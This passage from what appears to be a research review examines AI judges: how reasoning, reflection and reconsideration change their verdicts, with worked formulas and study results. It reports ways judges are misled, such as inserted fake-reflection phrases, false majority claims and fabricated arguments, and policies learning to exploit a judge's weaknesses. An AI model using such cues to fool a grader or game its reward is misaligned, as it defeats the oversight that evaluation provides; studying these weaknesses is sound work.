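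A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge did not predict how well models trained with it would score on the gold standard. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, yet the models trained with it received poor gold-standard scores. Reasoning was not enough either, since the judge trained by rewards alone also reasoned before scoring but did not produce high gold-standard scores. The judges that did had learned from the gold-standard judge's own traces, and longer traces worked better. These judges may have learned the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so that text that misled the smaller judge also misled the larger one. GPT-4.1 was misled too, which suggests that many judges share some of these weaknesses.

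### How reasoning narrows the spread of scores

Reasoning can also remove information from a judge's scores. Just before a judge writes a score, the model assigns a probability to each possible one. A developer can take the most probable score, or use the probabilities to calculate the mean:

mean score = Σ k × p(k)

where k runs over the possible scores. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60 per cent chance of a 7 and a 40 per cent chance of an 8. It gives answer B a 60 per cent chance of a 7, a 30 per cent chance of a 6 and a 10 per cent chance of an 8. The most probable score is 7 for both, which is a tie. The means are 7.4 and 6.8, so A wins. If the judge first writes that each answer is good but has a minor flaw, it may then put almost all the probability on 7 both times, and the means will tie as well.

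Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models score answers with and without writing a brief explanation first. When GPT-4o scored single answers from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of its scores was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. When the researchers used the mean score, judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7 per cent with the explanation and 79.3 without it. The effect of explaining first can depend on which score a developer uses. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0 to 85.1 per cent when the researchers used the most probable score, but lowered it from 88.0 to 87.4 when they used the mean.

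The results differed when judges named the better answer. The smaller models usually did better with an explanation, and one of them, Prometheus-2-7B, fell from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent without it. The explanations were short and came from older models, so the effects may differ in size with extended thinking.

The uncertainty does not necessarily disappear when a judge reasons. If a judge can write many different traces for the same case, the variance of its scores has two parts:

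total variance = average variance within a trace + variance between the mean scores of different traces

The score probabilities at the end of a single trace reflect how firmly that trace has settled the matter, and are a weak guide to how clear the case was to begin with. A judge may be almost certain of a 7 after one trace and almost certain of a 5 after another. Sampling several traces and averaging the scores can recover some of the lost spread. In Apollo Research's tests, however, repeated runs mainly helped the smaller judges, and averaging scores from different models worked better.

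This problem predates reasoning models. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to be harmless using feedback from another model. The feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing between two responses. It usually stated in its reasoning which response was better, so it then gave that response a probability close to 100 per cent. These probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often the model was right. Anthropic therefore limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent, so that 98 per cent became 60 and 3 per cent became 40. Training on the limited values gave better and more robust behaviour. The limits preserved which response the model preferred but discarded most of the information about how strongly it preferred it.

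### Reasoning that remains when thinking is off

All these comparisons depend on the model not reasoning in one of the two conditions. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, checked what six models write when their thinking setting is off, using questions with definite answers. Another model judged whether any visible text contained a step of reasoning. With thinking off or at its minimum, 5 per cent of outputs on yes/no questions contained such a step, compared with 46 per cent on multiple-choice questions and nearly 100 per cent on open-ended questions. The models had moved their reasoning from the thinking block into the answer.

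A judge may still reason with thinking turned off, even when it only has to choose between two answers. Lei and colleagues also rewrote mathematical multiple-choice questions as yes/no questions about whether a proposed answer was correct, which is close to what a judge does. Qwen3-32B still reasoned visibly in 37 per cent of its outputs with thinking off. If a judge does the same, comparing its verdicts with thinking on and off will understate how much reasoning helps, probably most of all in mathematics, where the measured gains are already largest.

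Stricter controls can lower accuracy. Telling the models to answer without any reasoning lowered the share of open-ended outputs with visible reasoning to 62 per cent, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the researchers started the model's reply with the words "The answer is", so that an answer had to come next, accuracy fell by 51 points on open-ended questions and by 9 on yes/no questions. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar format, so comparisons with a judge forced to answer this way could overstate how much reasoning helps.

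The condition with thinking on can be just as uneven. Liu and colleagues found that their smallest judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, often produced no trace even with thinking on. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), average thinking length ranged from 33 tokens for a Claude model to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Turning thinking on barely changed how much the five models agreed with one another, but for some of them it added only a sentence or two. Apollo Research could not turn thinking off completely in two Gemini models, so it treats their measured gains as lower bounds.

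### What a gain in accuracy says about the reasons

If a judge becomes more accurate with thinking on, and the baseline is reasonably clean, then writing the trace helped it reach the right verdict. The judge may have used the reasons it wrote down, the extra tokens may have given it more steps of computation regardless of their content, or the model may work better in the mode that its developers trained most heavily. Only the first explanation would make the trace a record of the judge's reasons.

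The averages also do not show how often the trace changed the verdict. In the tests by Jayarao and colleagues, the largest judge was right on 95.1 per cent of the ordinary chat comparisons without thinking and on 96.1 per cent with it. It must therefore have been right both with and without thinking on at least 91 per cent of the comparisons (95.1 + 96.1 − 100). In those cases the judge reached the same verdict without the trace, and the trace may describe the decision accurately or only justify it. Where thinking changed the verdict, the comparison does not identify which part of the trace was responsible.

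## Experiments that ask a model to reconsider its answer

Turning thinking on or off tests the whole trace at once. Another kind of experiment has the model reflect on an answer it has already reached, then compares the answers before and after. This separates the effect of reflection from the effect of the reasoning that led to the first answer.

### When a second look improves accuracy

Suppose a judge is right with probability a. When it reconsiders, it repairs a share c of its wrong verdicts and spoils a share r of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

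(1 − a)c − ar

A judge with a = 0.80 gets 80 of 100 cases right at first. If c = 0.20 and r = 0.05, reconsidering corrects four of its 20 errors and makes four of its 80 correct verdicts wrong. Eight verdicts have changed, probably with new reasons for each, but accuracy is still 80 per cent.

Reconsidering breaks even when the ratio of the repair rate to the spoil rate, c / r, equals a / (1 − a), where a is the judge's initial accuracy. A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time gains if this ratio is above 1.5. The ratio has to exceed 4 at 80 per cent accuracy and 19 at 95 per cent. Accurate judges therefore have little to gain from reconsidering unless they can tell their wrong verdicts from their right ones. If a judge choosing between two answers switched 10 per cent of its verdicts at random, c and r would both be 0.10, and an initial accuracy of 80 per cent would fall to 74 per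 cent.

Experiments that return only wrong answers to the model measure how often it corrects them, but not how often it changes right answers to wrong ones. Experiments that report only accuracy before and after reconsideration give the net effect, which can be zero because no answers changed or because corrections and new errors cancelled out.

### Reflection in problem solving

The most detailed counts come from tasks other than judging, namely solving problems and writing test questions. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems in *First Try Matters*. They used another language model to mark each point in a trace where the model had arrived at a candidate answer, and counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. They called a reflection confirmatory if the answer stayed the same, whether right or wrong,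 and corrective if it changed from wrong to right. More than 90 per cent of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent were corrective.

The 2 per cent is a share of all reflections, so it is not the repair rate c. A good check should confirm a right answer, and the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. One trace can also confirm the same answer several times. The net effect on accuracy is more informative, and it was small. Final answers were between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates, depending on the model, while the reflections took up a considerable share of the tokens, between 16.8 and 47.8 per cent.

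Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on traces cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, while keeping the total amount of training text constant. Models trained on traces with six candidates were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Reflective traces can therefore be good training material even if the model rarely corrects itself.

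*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on a task with many possible answers: writing new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People are tempted to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing question. Only 59 of 256 first attempts passed. The model then explained why each failed question had failed, wrote itself advice, and tried again.

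The share of valid questions rose from 23.0 to 44.1 per cent. The models rewrote only the questions that had failed, so they could not make a valid question invalid, and r was zero by design. This implies a repair rate of about 27 per cent (0.211 / 0.770). When the second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way as the first in 85 per cent of cases: 89 per cent when the models just tried again, and about 84 per cent when they used their own advice. Diagnosing the fault therefore did little to prevent it, which supports the researchers' view that many of the successful second attempts were lucky.

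Some models check an answer without being asked. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the checks that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, made after their first answers to mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning. The phrase "let me double-check" in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model has tested its answer.

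These results may not carry over to judging. Correcting a mistake should be easier for a judge choosing between two answers, because a judge that abandons the wrong one can only move to the right one, while a model that abandons a wrong answer to a mathematics problem may find another wrong answer. But a judge often has less to check its verdict against, since no calculation can establish which of two travel articles is better.

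### Misleading cues and self-reflection prompts

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning protects judges from cues, meaning details that should not affect a verdict. They compared two reasoning models with three models that do not write long reasoning traces. The models judged pairs of answers from four preference datasets and answered factual questions, with ten options each, in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology.

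One cue was a false statement that most people favoured the wrong answer. On the preference data, it lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by an average of 20.5 points, compared with 32.5 for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family. A reasoning model built from Llama 3.3 lost about 28 points, compared with 36.5 for Llama 3.3 itself. The reasoning models were somewhat more resistant than their non-reasoning counterparts, but they still often followed the supposed majority. GPT-4o, which does not write a long trace, lost only about 7 points, so differences between model families mattered more than reasoning did.

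The order of the answers also affected the verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70 per cent of preference cases when the better answer came first and 81 per cent when it came second. Wang, Lou and colleagues suspected that the models treated the first answer as a step in a line of reasoning and the second as its conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The phrase has no bearing on the quality of either answer, but it increased the DeepSeek models' preference for the second. The researchers call this superficial reflection bias. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed it too and started with an even stronger preference for the second answer.

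They then added an instruction to the prompt telling the judge to reflect on its reasoning, check whether it was biased, and adjust if so. The judge still gave only one verdict, so the instruction asked it to reflect while reaching that verdict, not to reconsider a finished one. For comparison, they tried a prompt that warned against specific biases, such as deferring to popular opinion or to experts, and a prompt with five worked examples of resisting the bias in question. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the five models, in percentage points, when the case contained a misleading cue. The preference cases come from the Truthy-DPO dataset.

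| Cue and type of case | Accuracy with cue | General self-reflection | Biases named | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, preference | 47% | +10 | +19 | +27 |
| False majority, chemistry | 50% | +8 | −2 | +4 |
| False authority, preference | 64% | +1 | +2 | +14 |
| False authority, chemistry | 39% | +16 | +14 | +12 |

The paper's main figures, reductions in bias of up to 10 per cent on preference data and 16 per cent on factual data, are the largest average gains from self-reflection. The prompt had little effect on judges' preference for an answer's position. There is also little evidence for the paper's conclusion that reasoning models benefited more. On the chemistry questions, reasoning and non-reasoning models gained almost equally, by about 8 points with the false majority and 16 with the false authority. The comparisons in the table cover only cases with a misleading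 cue. A prompt that makes judges suspicious of popular or expert opinion could make verdicts worse where that opinion is right.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) followed up with 17 models in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* and found that self-reflection could reduce accuracy. They inserted short phrases such as "Let me think" between two answers and always put the wrong answer second. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 per cent in the most vulnerable preference cases and usually by 2 to 9 per cent on factual questions. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, fell from 79 to 65 per cent on preference data. Because the wrong answer was always second, this test alone cannot show whether the phrases drew models towards the second answer or confused them generally, but the earlier experiment suggests the former.

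After the two answers, the researchers also added fabricated arguments for the wrong one. A bare assertion, such as a claim that most experts agreed with that answer, misled the models more than a passage imitating reflection and a change of mind. On preference data, reasoning models kept their original verdict in 40 per cent of cases after the bare assertion and in 60 per cent after the fake reflection.

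Prompts that warned about these tricks or asked for self-reflection improved accuracy on chemistry questions by 6 to 10 per cent when the cue was a short phrase. On preference data, self-reflection sometimes made reasoning models less accurate. The paper gives the largest loss as 8 per cent in one place and 6 per cent in another, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. This difference between chemistry and preference questions makes sense if a judge needs something to check its answer against. A judge that doubts its answer to a chemistry question can work through the chemistry again, but one that doubts its preference between two acceptable replies may have no better basis for choosing.

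### A model that reviews its own labels

Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, had a model review its own answers. The model first labelled tweets as supporting, opposing or taking no position on a topic, with slightly different labels for tweets about company mergers. It then evaluated its labels and revised any it found inadequate. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives each label equal weight, however rare it is.

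| Tweets | First label | After review |
|---|---|---|
| German tweets on Covid-19 measures | 45.2 | 51.6 |
| English tweets on Covid-19 | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| English tweets on politics and public issues | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| English tweets on company mergers | 60.3 | 60.2 |

The review clearly helped only with the German tweets. Beck and colleagues found that it tended to change labels to neutral, and 80 per cent of the German tweets were neutral, so the large gain seems to come from a general tendency that happened to suit that dataset. On the other datasets, which were more balanced, the revisions included both corrections and new errors. The scores for the merger tweets hardly changed, but that does not mean the model kept its original labels. A user reading the revised labels could easily mistake the shift to neutral for careful reconsideration of each tweet.

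### The Martingale Score

Reflection can also make a model more confident in a verdict without changing it. Greater confidence is justified if the model has found new support for the verdict. To tell this apart from a habit of agreeing with itself, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used a rule from probability theory. If a reasoner updates its beliefs rationally, the average of the beliefs it may hold later equals the belief it holds now:

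E[later belief − present belief | present belief] = 0

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to answer A being better than answer B, and is about to check a date in A. The probability will rise to 0.9 if the date is right and fall to 0.3 if it is wrong. These figures are consistent only if the judge gives the date a two-in-three chance of being right, because 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. The check may change the probability a lot, but the starting probability alone should not predict an average change in either direction. If the judge instead interprets the evidence so generously that it finds the date right nine times in ten, the average probability after checking will be 0.84, a drift towards the answer it already rated higher.

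To measure such drift over many cases, He and colleagues fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. In the following invented example, a judge considers four pairs of answers, and its belief is the probability it gives that answer A is better.

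| Starting belief | Later belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |

The slope M is the sum of each change times its starting belief's distance from the mean, divided by the sum of the squared distances. The mean starting belief is 0.50 and the mean change is zero, so M = 0.014 / 0.20 = 0.07. This small drift compounds. If it continued at this rate for ten steps, a belief of 0.60 would reach about 0.70. No belief would cross 0.50, so the judge would become more confident, but its verdicts and accuracy would stay the same.

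He and colleagues calculated the score for six models on three kinds of task: forecasting events, discussing contested opinions, and deciding from a paper's abstract and reviews whether a conference should accept it. The paper decisions are the closest to judging. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions.

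Telling the models to think critically and challenge their initial beliefs hardly helped. The average score over all tasks was 0.075 without this instruction and 0.072 with it. For GPT-4o's paper decisions, the score rose from 0.073 to 0.103 with the instruction.

A positive score does not prove that a model is reasoning badly, because the model may have started out too cautious. For example, if a judge first gives some answers a 60 per cent chance of being better and they turn out to be better 80 per cent of the time, careful checking should raise those beliefs on average. Traces may also open with tentative language and close with firm language. But random errors in estimating the starting beliefs cannot explain why the score was nearly always positive, because they would push it down.

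The researchers answer the first objection by noting that higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. If the models had merely been overcoming excessive caution, higher scores would more likely have gone with more accurate forecasts. The researchers did not find this link for paper decisions, and they suggest this may be because acceptance decisions are themselves an unreliable standard. For that task, which is the one most like judging, there is evidence of drift but no evidence that the drift does harm.

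The score also measures only beliefs expressed in the text. Determining whether the model had settled on an answer before it wrote anything requires examining its activations.

### New questions and new evidence

A plausible hypothesis is that reconsidering an answer helps when it introduces a question or evidence that the first attempt left out. Repeating the same reasoning about the same material gives a model little basis for changing its answer.

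*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, on scenarios in which organisations' use of generative AI was correlated with some outcome, but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. Depending on the model, they declined to draw a causal conclusion in 91.7 to 100 per cent of responses when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7 to 18.3 per cent when asked for practical advice. Okumura then added the sentence "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", and the share of cautious responses rose to between 71.4 and 100 per cent.

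The models could clearly recognise the problem once a prompt named it. But caution was the right response in every scenario, so a model that became cautious whenever anyone mentioned causes would have scored just as well, even though it would have done badly on cases with good causal evidence. The experiment therefore shows a high repair rate but cannot measure the spoil rate. Showing that the prompt's wording caused the improvement would also require comparing it with a plain request to reconsider.

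Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on mathematics problems. They took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut the trace off just after that answer. They then prompted the model to consider what had caused the result, what would have happened under other choices, and how to change its strategy. The models reached the right answer in 43 cases, or 69 per cent. They did far better than in their unprompted checks, though they might have solved some of the 43 on any second attempt.

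These cases were also all errors, so the experiment did not measure how often the prompt makes a correct answer wrong. DeepSeek-R1 had solved 87 per cent of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. If the prompt repaired 69 per cent of its errors there, using it on every answer would leave the score unchanged if it also made about 10 per cent of the correct answers wrong (0.13 × 0.69 / 0.87).

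Evidence is mixed on whether asking judge models a more specific question helps. When Wang, Lou and colleagues showed judges a false majority opinion, naming the biases worked better than general self-reflection on preference cases but worse on chemistry questions. The effect of adding evidence is easier to assess because one study compared it directly with ordinary reflection.

Judges often give different verdicts on the same case in different languages, and Fu and Lu (2026) used these conflicts in *When Languages Disagree* to make a judge reconsider. The judge had to decide whether a proposed answer was correct. In one example, a bag rips when a boy puts a toy in it, because "it was too flimsy", and the judge has to decide whether "it" means the bag. The judge translated each case into other languages and gave a separate verdict and rationale for each version. If the verdicts conflicted,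 it received all of them with their rationales and ruled again, for up to three rounds. For comparison, the same judge reflected repeatedly on the case in its original language only.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of cases.

| Cases | First verdict | Reflection alone | Reflection with rationales from other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 58.6 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
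| Ambiguous pronouns (Wino-X) | 67.0 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Wino-X, translation version | 49.0 | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 74.5 | 75.6 | 78.8 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 62.5 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| Specialist knowledge (MMLU-ProX) | 56.2 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

Reflection alone gained 1.4 points on average, and reflection with the other rationales gained 3.7. The second method also used more computation, but sampling several verdicts in the original language and taking a vote was hardly better than using a single verdict. A majority vote across languages scored 49.0 per cent on the questions about cause and effect, well below the single verdict. The judge therefore seems to have benefited from the content of the rationales, not just from counting verdicts.

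Fu and Lu also counted how many verdicts changed in the first round of reconsideration and how many of those changes were repairs. They grouped cases by agreement, the share of pairs of language versions that received the same verdict. If three of four versions agree, for example, three of the six pairs match and agreement is 0.5. Every verdict was either "correct" or "incorrect", so any change that was not a repair turned a right verdict into a wrong one. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and, like them, give percentages of all verdicts in the group.

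| Agreement between versions | Changed | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 18.1 | 11.9 | 6.2 | +5.7 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 17.6 | 13.5 | 4.1 | +9.5 |

This calculation assumes the repair figures are shares of all verdicts. The paper's wording could also mean shares of the wrong verdicts. But accuracy would then have fallen in every group unless the judge started well below chance, which does not fit the overall gains.

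When the versions mostly agreed, and the judge therefore saw little that conflicted with its verdict, reconsidering spoiled almost as many verdicts as it repaired. When they disagreed, it repaired about two verdicts for every one it spoiled in the middle group, and more than three for every one in the last. This fits the hypothesis, but the judge's first verdicts were probably less accurate where the versions disagreed, which would leave more errors to repair. The net gains therefore do not show how much c and r themselves differed between groups.

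The judge wrote all the translations and rationales itself, so it received no outside facts. The new evidence consisted of considerations it could already produce but had left out of its first attempt. Stronger judges benefited too. On the cause-and-effect questions, GPT-4.1 improved from 82.8 to 85.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5 to 88.6 per cent.

New information can also mislead a judge. A false report of majority opinion, or an author's name revealed after the verdict, can prompt a revision without bearing on the quality of the answer. Even useful disagreement can go on too long. When Fu and Lu let the judge continue beyond three rounds, its verdicts became even more consistent across languages but less accurate.

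## Comparisons of a judge's reasons with its verdict and with human reasons

Researchers can compare a judge's written reasons with its verdict, to see whether the reasons support it, or with the reasons people gave for the same case, to estimate roughly whether the judge's reasons are sound. Both comparisons need only text, so researchers can run them on thousands of cases without access to the model.

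### Recovering the verdict from the rationale

Mikhailov and colleagues made both comparisons with *PRIMEAPE*, a collection of 2,205 pairs of answers to requests in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. A person compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing the better answer or a tie on each and explaining each choice in two or three sentences. Twelve AI judges then evaluated the same pairs.

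The researchers used a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, to determine which verdict each rationale implied. For each rationale, the classifier assigned probabilities to three statements: that answer A was better, that answer B was better, and that they were equally good. The researchers took the most probable statement as the implied verdict. They also used the classifier to estimate how much of the human rationale the judge's rationale covered. The table gives percentages for five of the judges and for the human annotators.

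| Writer of the rationale | Implied verdict matches the writer's own | Human reasons covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7 | 32.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1 | 25.1 |
| Human annotators | 82.7 | – |

Claude Sonnet 4 covered more of the human reasons than any other judge, but its rationales matched its own verdicts less often than most other judges' did. The ranking of judges therefore depends on whether their reasons are compared with their own verdicts or with human reasons.

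The classifier's own errors probably explain most of the gap between the human score of 82.7 and 100, since people who read a sample of 75 human rationales recovered the writer's choice from 99 per cent of them. In Yoruba, the classifier chose A for all 13 human rationales that described B as best in every respect, and the researchers left that language out of the scores. In small samples, the classifier agreed with human readers on 95 per cent of Gemini's rationales but only 54 per cent of Qwen3-32B's, so Gemini's lead may partly reflect a style that is easier to classify.

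When a judge's verdict contradicted the human label, 65.8 per cent of its rationales still implied that verdict, compared with about 76 per cent when the two agreed. Human readers recovered 87 per cent of the wrong verdicts from the rationales and 85 per cent of the correct ones. A supporting rationale is therefore almost no evidence that the verdict is right. The rationales covered 21 to 23 per cent of the human reasons when the verdict was wrong and 36 to 39 per cent when it was correct. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because people who prefer different answers will usually give different reasons.

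Many rationales support the verdict simply by announcing it. To test how much this matters, the researchers deleted every sentence containing a word such as "better", "preferred" or "equally". Among rationales with enough text left to read, most still pointed to the judge's own verdict, though the share fell from 70.7 to 64.3 per cent. For wrong verdicts, it fell from 64.4 to 59.0 per cent.

Sometimes the deletion instead caused the classifier to pick the wrong response. In one case, the request was about the unique selling points of an online survey tool. Gemini preferred B because A listed benefits common to all online software, such as automatic updates, as if they were unique to the tool. A person could still infer this preference without the opening sentence, but the classifier gave all three statements a probability near zero and picked A.

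### Ruling one way with evidence on both sides

Judges in *PRIMEAPE* declared ties much less often than people did. The five best judges agreed with each other but not with the human label in 8.9 per cent of comparisons. In 57 per cent of those cases, they preferred one answer where the annotator had seen a tie. A judge that avoids ties will sometimes pick one answer even when it has good reasons for both.

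Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied this tendency in fact-checking. The judge received a claim with human-collected evidence and could rule that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges ruled "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the dataset's label was "conflicting".

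Four newer judges gave a one-sided verdict on 21 to 48 per cent of 150 claims labelled "conflicting". The prompt defined "conflicting" in detail, told the judges not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and included three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts, the rates rose to between 59 and 64 per cent.

Xu then had each judge list the evidence for and against the claim, and afterwards give its verdict in a new conversation that included the list. The table shows how often the judge still ruled one way and how often its list had included evidence for the other side.

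| Judge | One-sided verdicts, no list | One-sided verdicts, with list | Of these, opposing evidence in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 |

Listing the evidence helped three of the four judges, but it did not always make them better at telling conflicting evidence from one-sided evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, but 11 more "conflicting" verdicts on claims whose evidence pointed one way. gpt-oss-120b gave 14 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, with no net increase in false "conflicting" verdicts. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about two-thirds of the remaining one-sided verdicts went against evidence that the judge itself had listed, typically two items.

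A one-sided verdict is not always wrong when the list has items on both sides, since a judge may reasonably find one side much weaker. The dataset's labels are also uncertain. When two reviewers independently examined 20 of the claims to decide which should stay "conflicting", one chose three and the other chose a different two. Xu therefore does not estimate how many of the verdicts people would consider wrong.

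However, two of the four judges were selective in reporting conflict. In a separate conversation that did not mention verdicts, Xu asked the judges whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had ruled one way and was wrong by the dataset's standard, and it quoted a passage for each side. It said yes for only 7.5 per cent of the one-sided claims it had judged correctly. Claude Sonnet 5's results were similar, at 28 of 45 and 11.6 per cent. The other two judges often missed conflicts that they had reported in their own verdicts, so Xu drew no conclusion about them from this test.

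Xu also recorded the probability that gpt-oss-120b assigned to its verdict as it wrote it. The judge wrote its reasoning first, and the verdict word it then chose had a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 outputs. Once the reasoning has reached a verdict, the final verdict matches it almost automatically. Checking whether the reasons are sufficient for the verdict would be a more demanding test of support.

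Sun and colleagues turn that question into a calculation. Each criterion k has a weight ωₖ, and the weights add up to 1. The comparison on each criterion runs from −1, if B is far better, to 1, if A is far better. The claims that survive checking set a lowest possible value Lₖ for each criterion, which is −1 if the rationale says nothing about it. The minimum support for a verdict of A is

Σ ωₖ Lₖ

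If this minimum is positive, A wins whatever the truth about the criteria that the rationale left out. Suppose a rationale establishes that A is more accurate by at least 0.5 and does not mention clarity. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3, the minimum is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05, so A wins. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the minimum is −0.1, and B could still be the better answer overall. A classifier that only checked which verdict the rationale implied would accept the rationale in both cases. The stricter test depends on the weights being right and on other models checking the claims correctly.

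### Whether asking for reasons improves the verdict

*PRIMEAPE* also compared verdicts with and without a request for rationales. When judges ruled on all five criteria together, giving a sentence or two of explanation for each raised their average macro-F1 by 1.4 points. When they ruled on one criterion at a time, explaining first lowered that average by 1.5 points, with the largest loss on truthfulness.

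Even the gain from explaining came mainly from three weak judges that often failed to give a readable verdict. They gained 7.0 points, while their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. Six of the other nine judges got worse. Among the seven judges that reliably gave readable verdicts, explaining made no difference when they ruled on all criteria together and lowered their scores by 2.0 points when they ruled on each criterion separately. The rationales were short, so these results are weak evidence about the value of extended thinking.

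Asking a judge for reasons can change its verdict even when the reasons come after the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether a Python function met its written requirements. Each task had a correct version of the function and a faulty one. One prompt asked only for yes or no, and another also asked for a short explanation after the answer. The table shows the error rates in per cent on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

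| Judge | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 6.7 | 14.6 |

Because the explanation came after the verdict, the request for an explanation must have made GPT-4o and Llama stricter. Asking for corrected code as well raised the share of correct code that GPT-4o rejected to 73.2 per cent. The models may have become stricter because a fault gives them something to explain, but Mistral became less strict.

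Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that accompanied rejections of correct code. Nearly half were claims of a general logic error, often without an example of an input that would make the code fail. Another 14 per cent relied on a requirement that was not in the task. The claims of a logic error support the verdict, since code with such an error should fail, but they are unsound because the code has no such error.

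### Counting the human reasons a judge recovers

Programs can test code, but most answers that judges compare have no such check. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore used human experts' reasons as the standard. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written explanations, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, leaving out general remarks and repetitions. They kept only cases with three to seven points. Each judge then listed five reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how well each reason matched each human point.

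The measure, called rationale consistency, is

RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / nₖ

where N is the number of cases, nₖ is the number of human points in case k, and Sₖ is the highest total score from pairing the judge's reasons with the human points. Each reason and each point can appear in only one pair. This stops a judge from earning credit for several points with one broad reason.

For the Tips advertisements, o3 scores 0.75, with three matches out of four, and o3-mini scores 0. A judge that combined the missing name and the broken limit into one reason would score only 0.25, even though it had found both faults.

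One of o3's three matching reasons was that the winning set left out the requested idea of playing in advance. A judge can therefore raise its rationale consistency by noting the winner's faults, even though those faults do not support the verdict.

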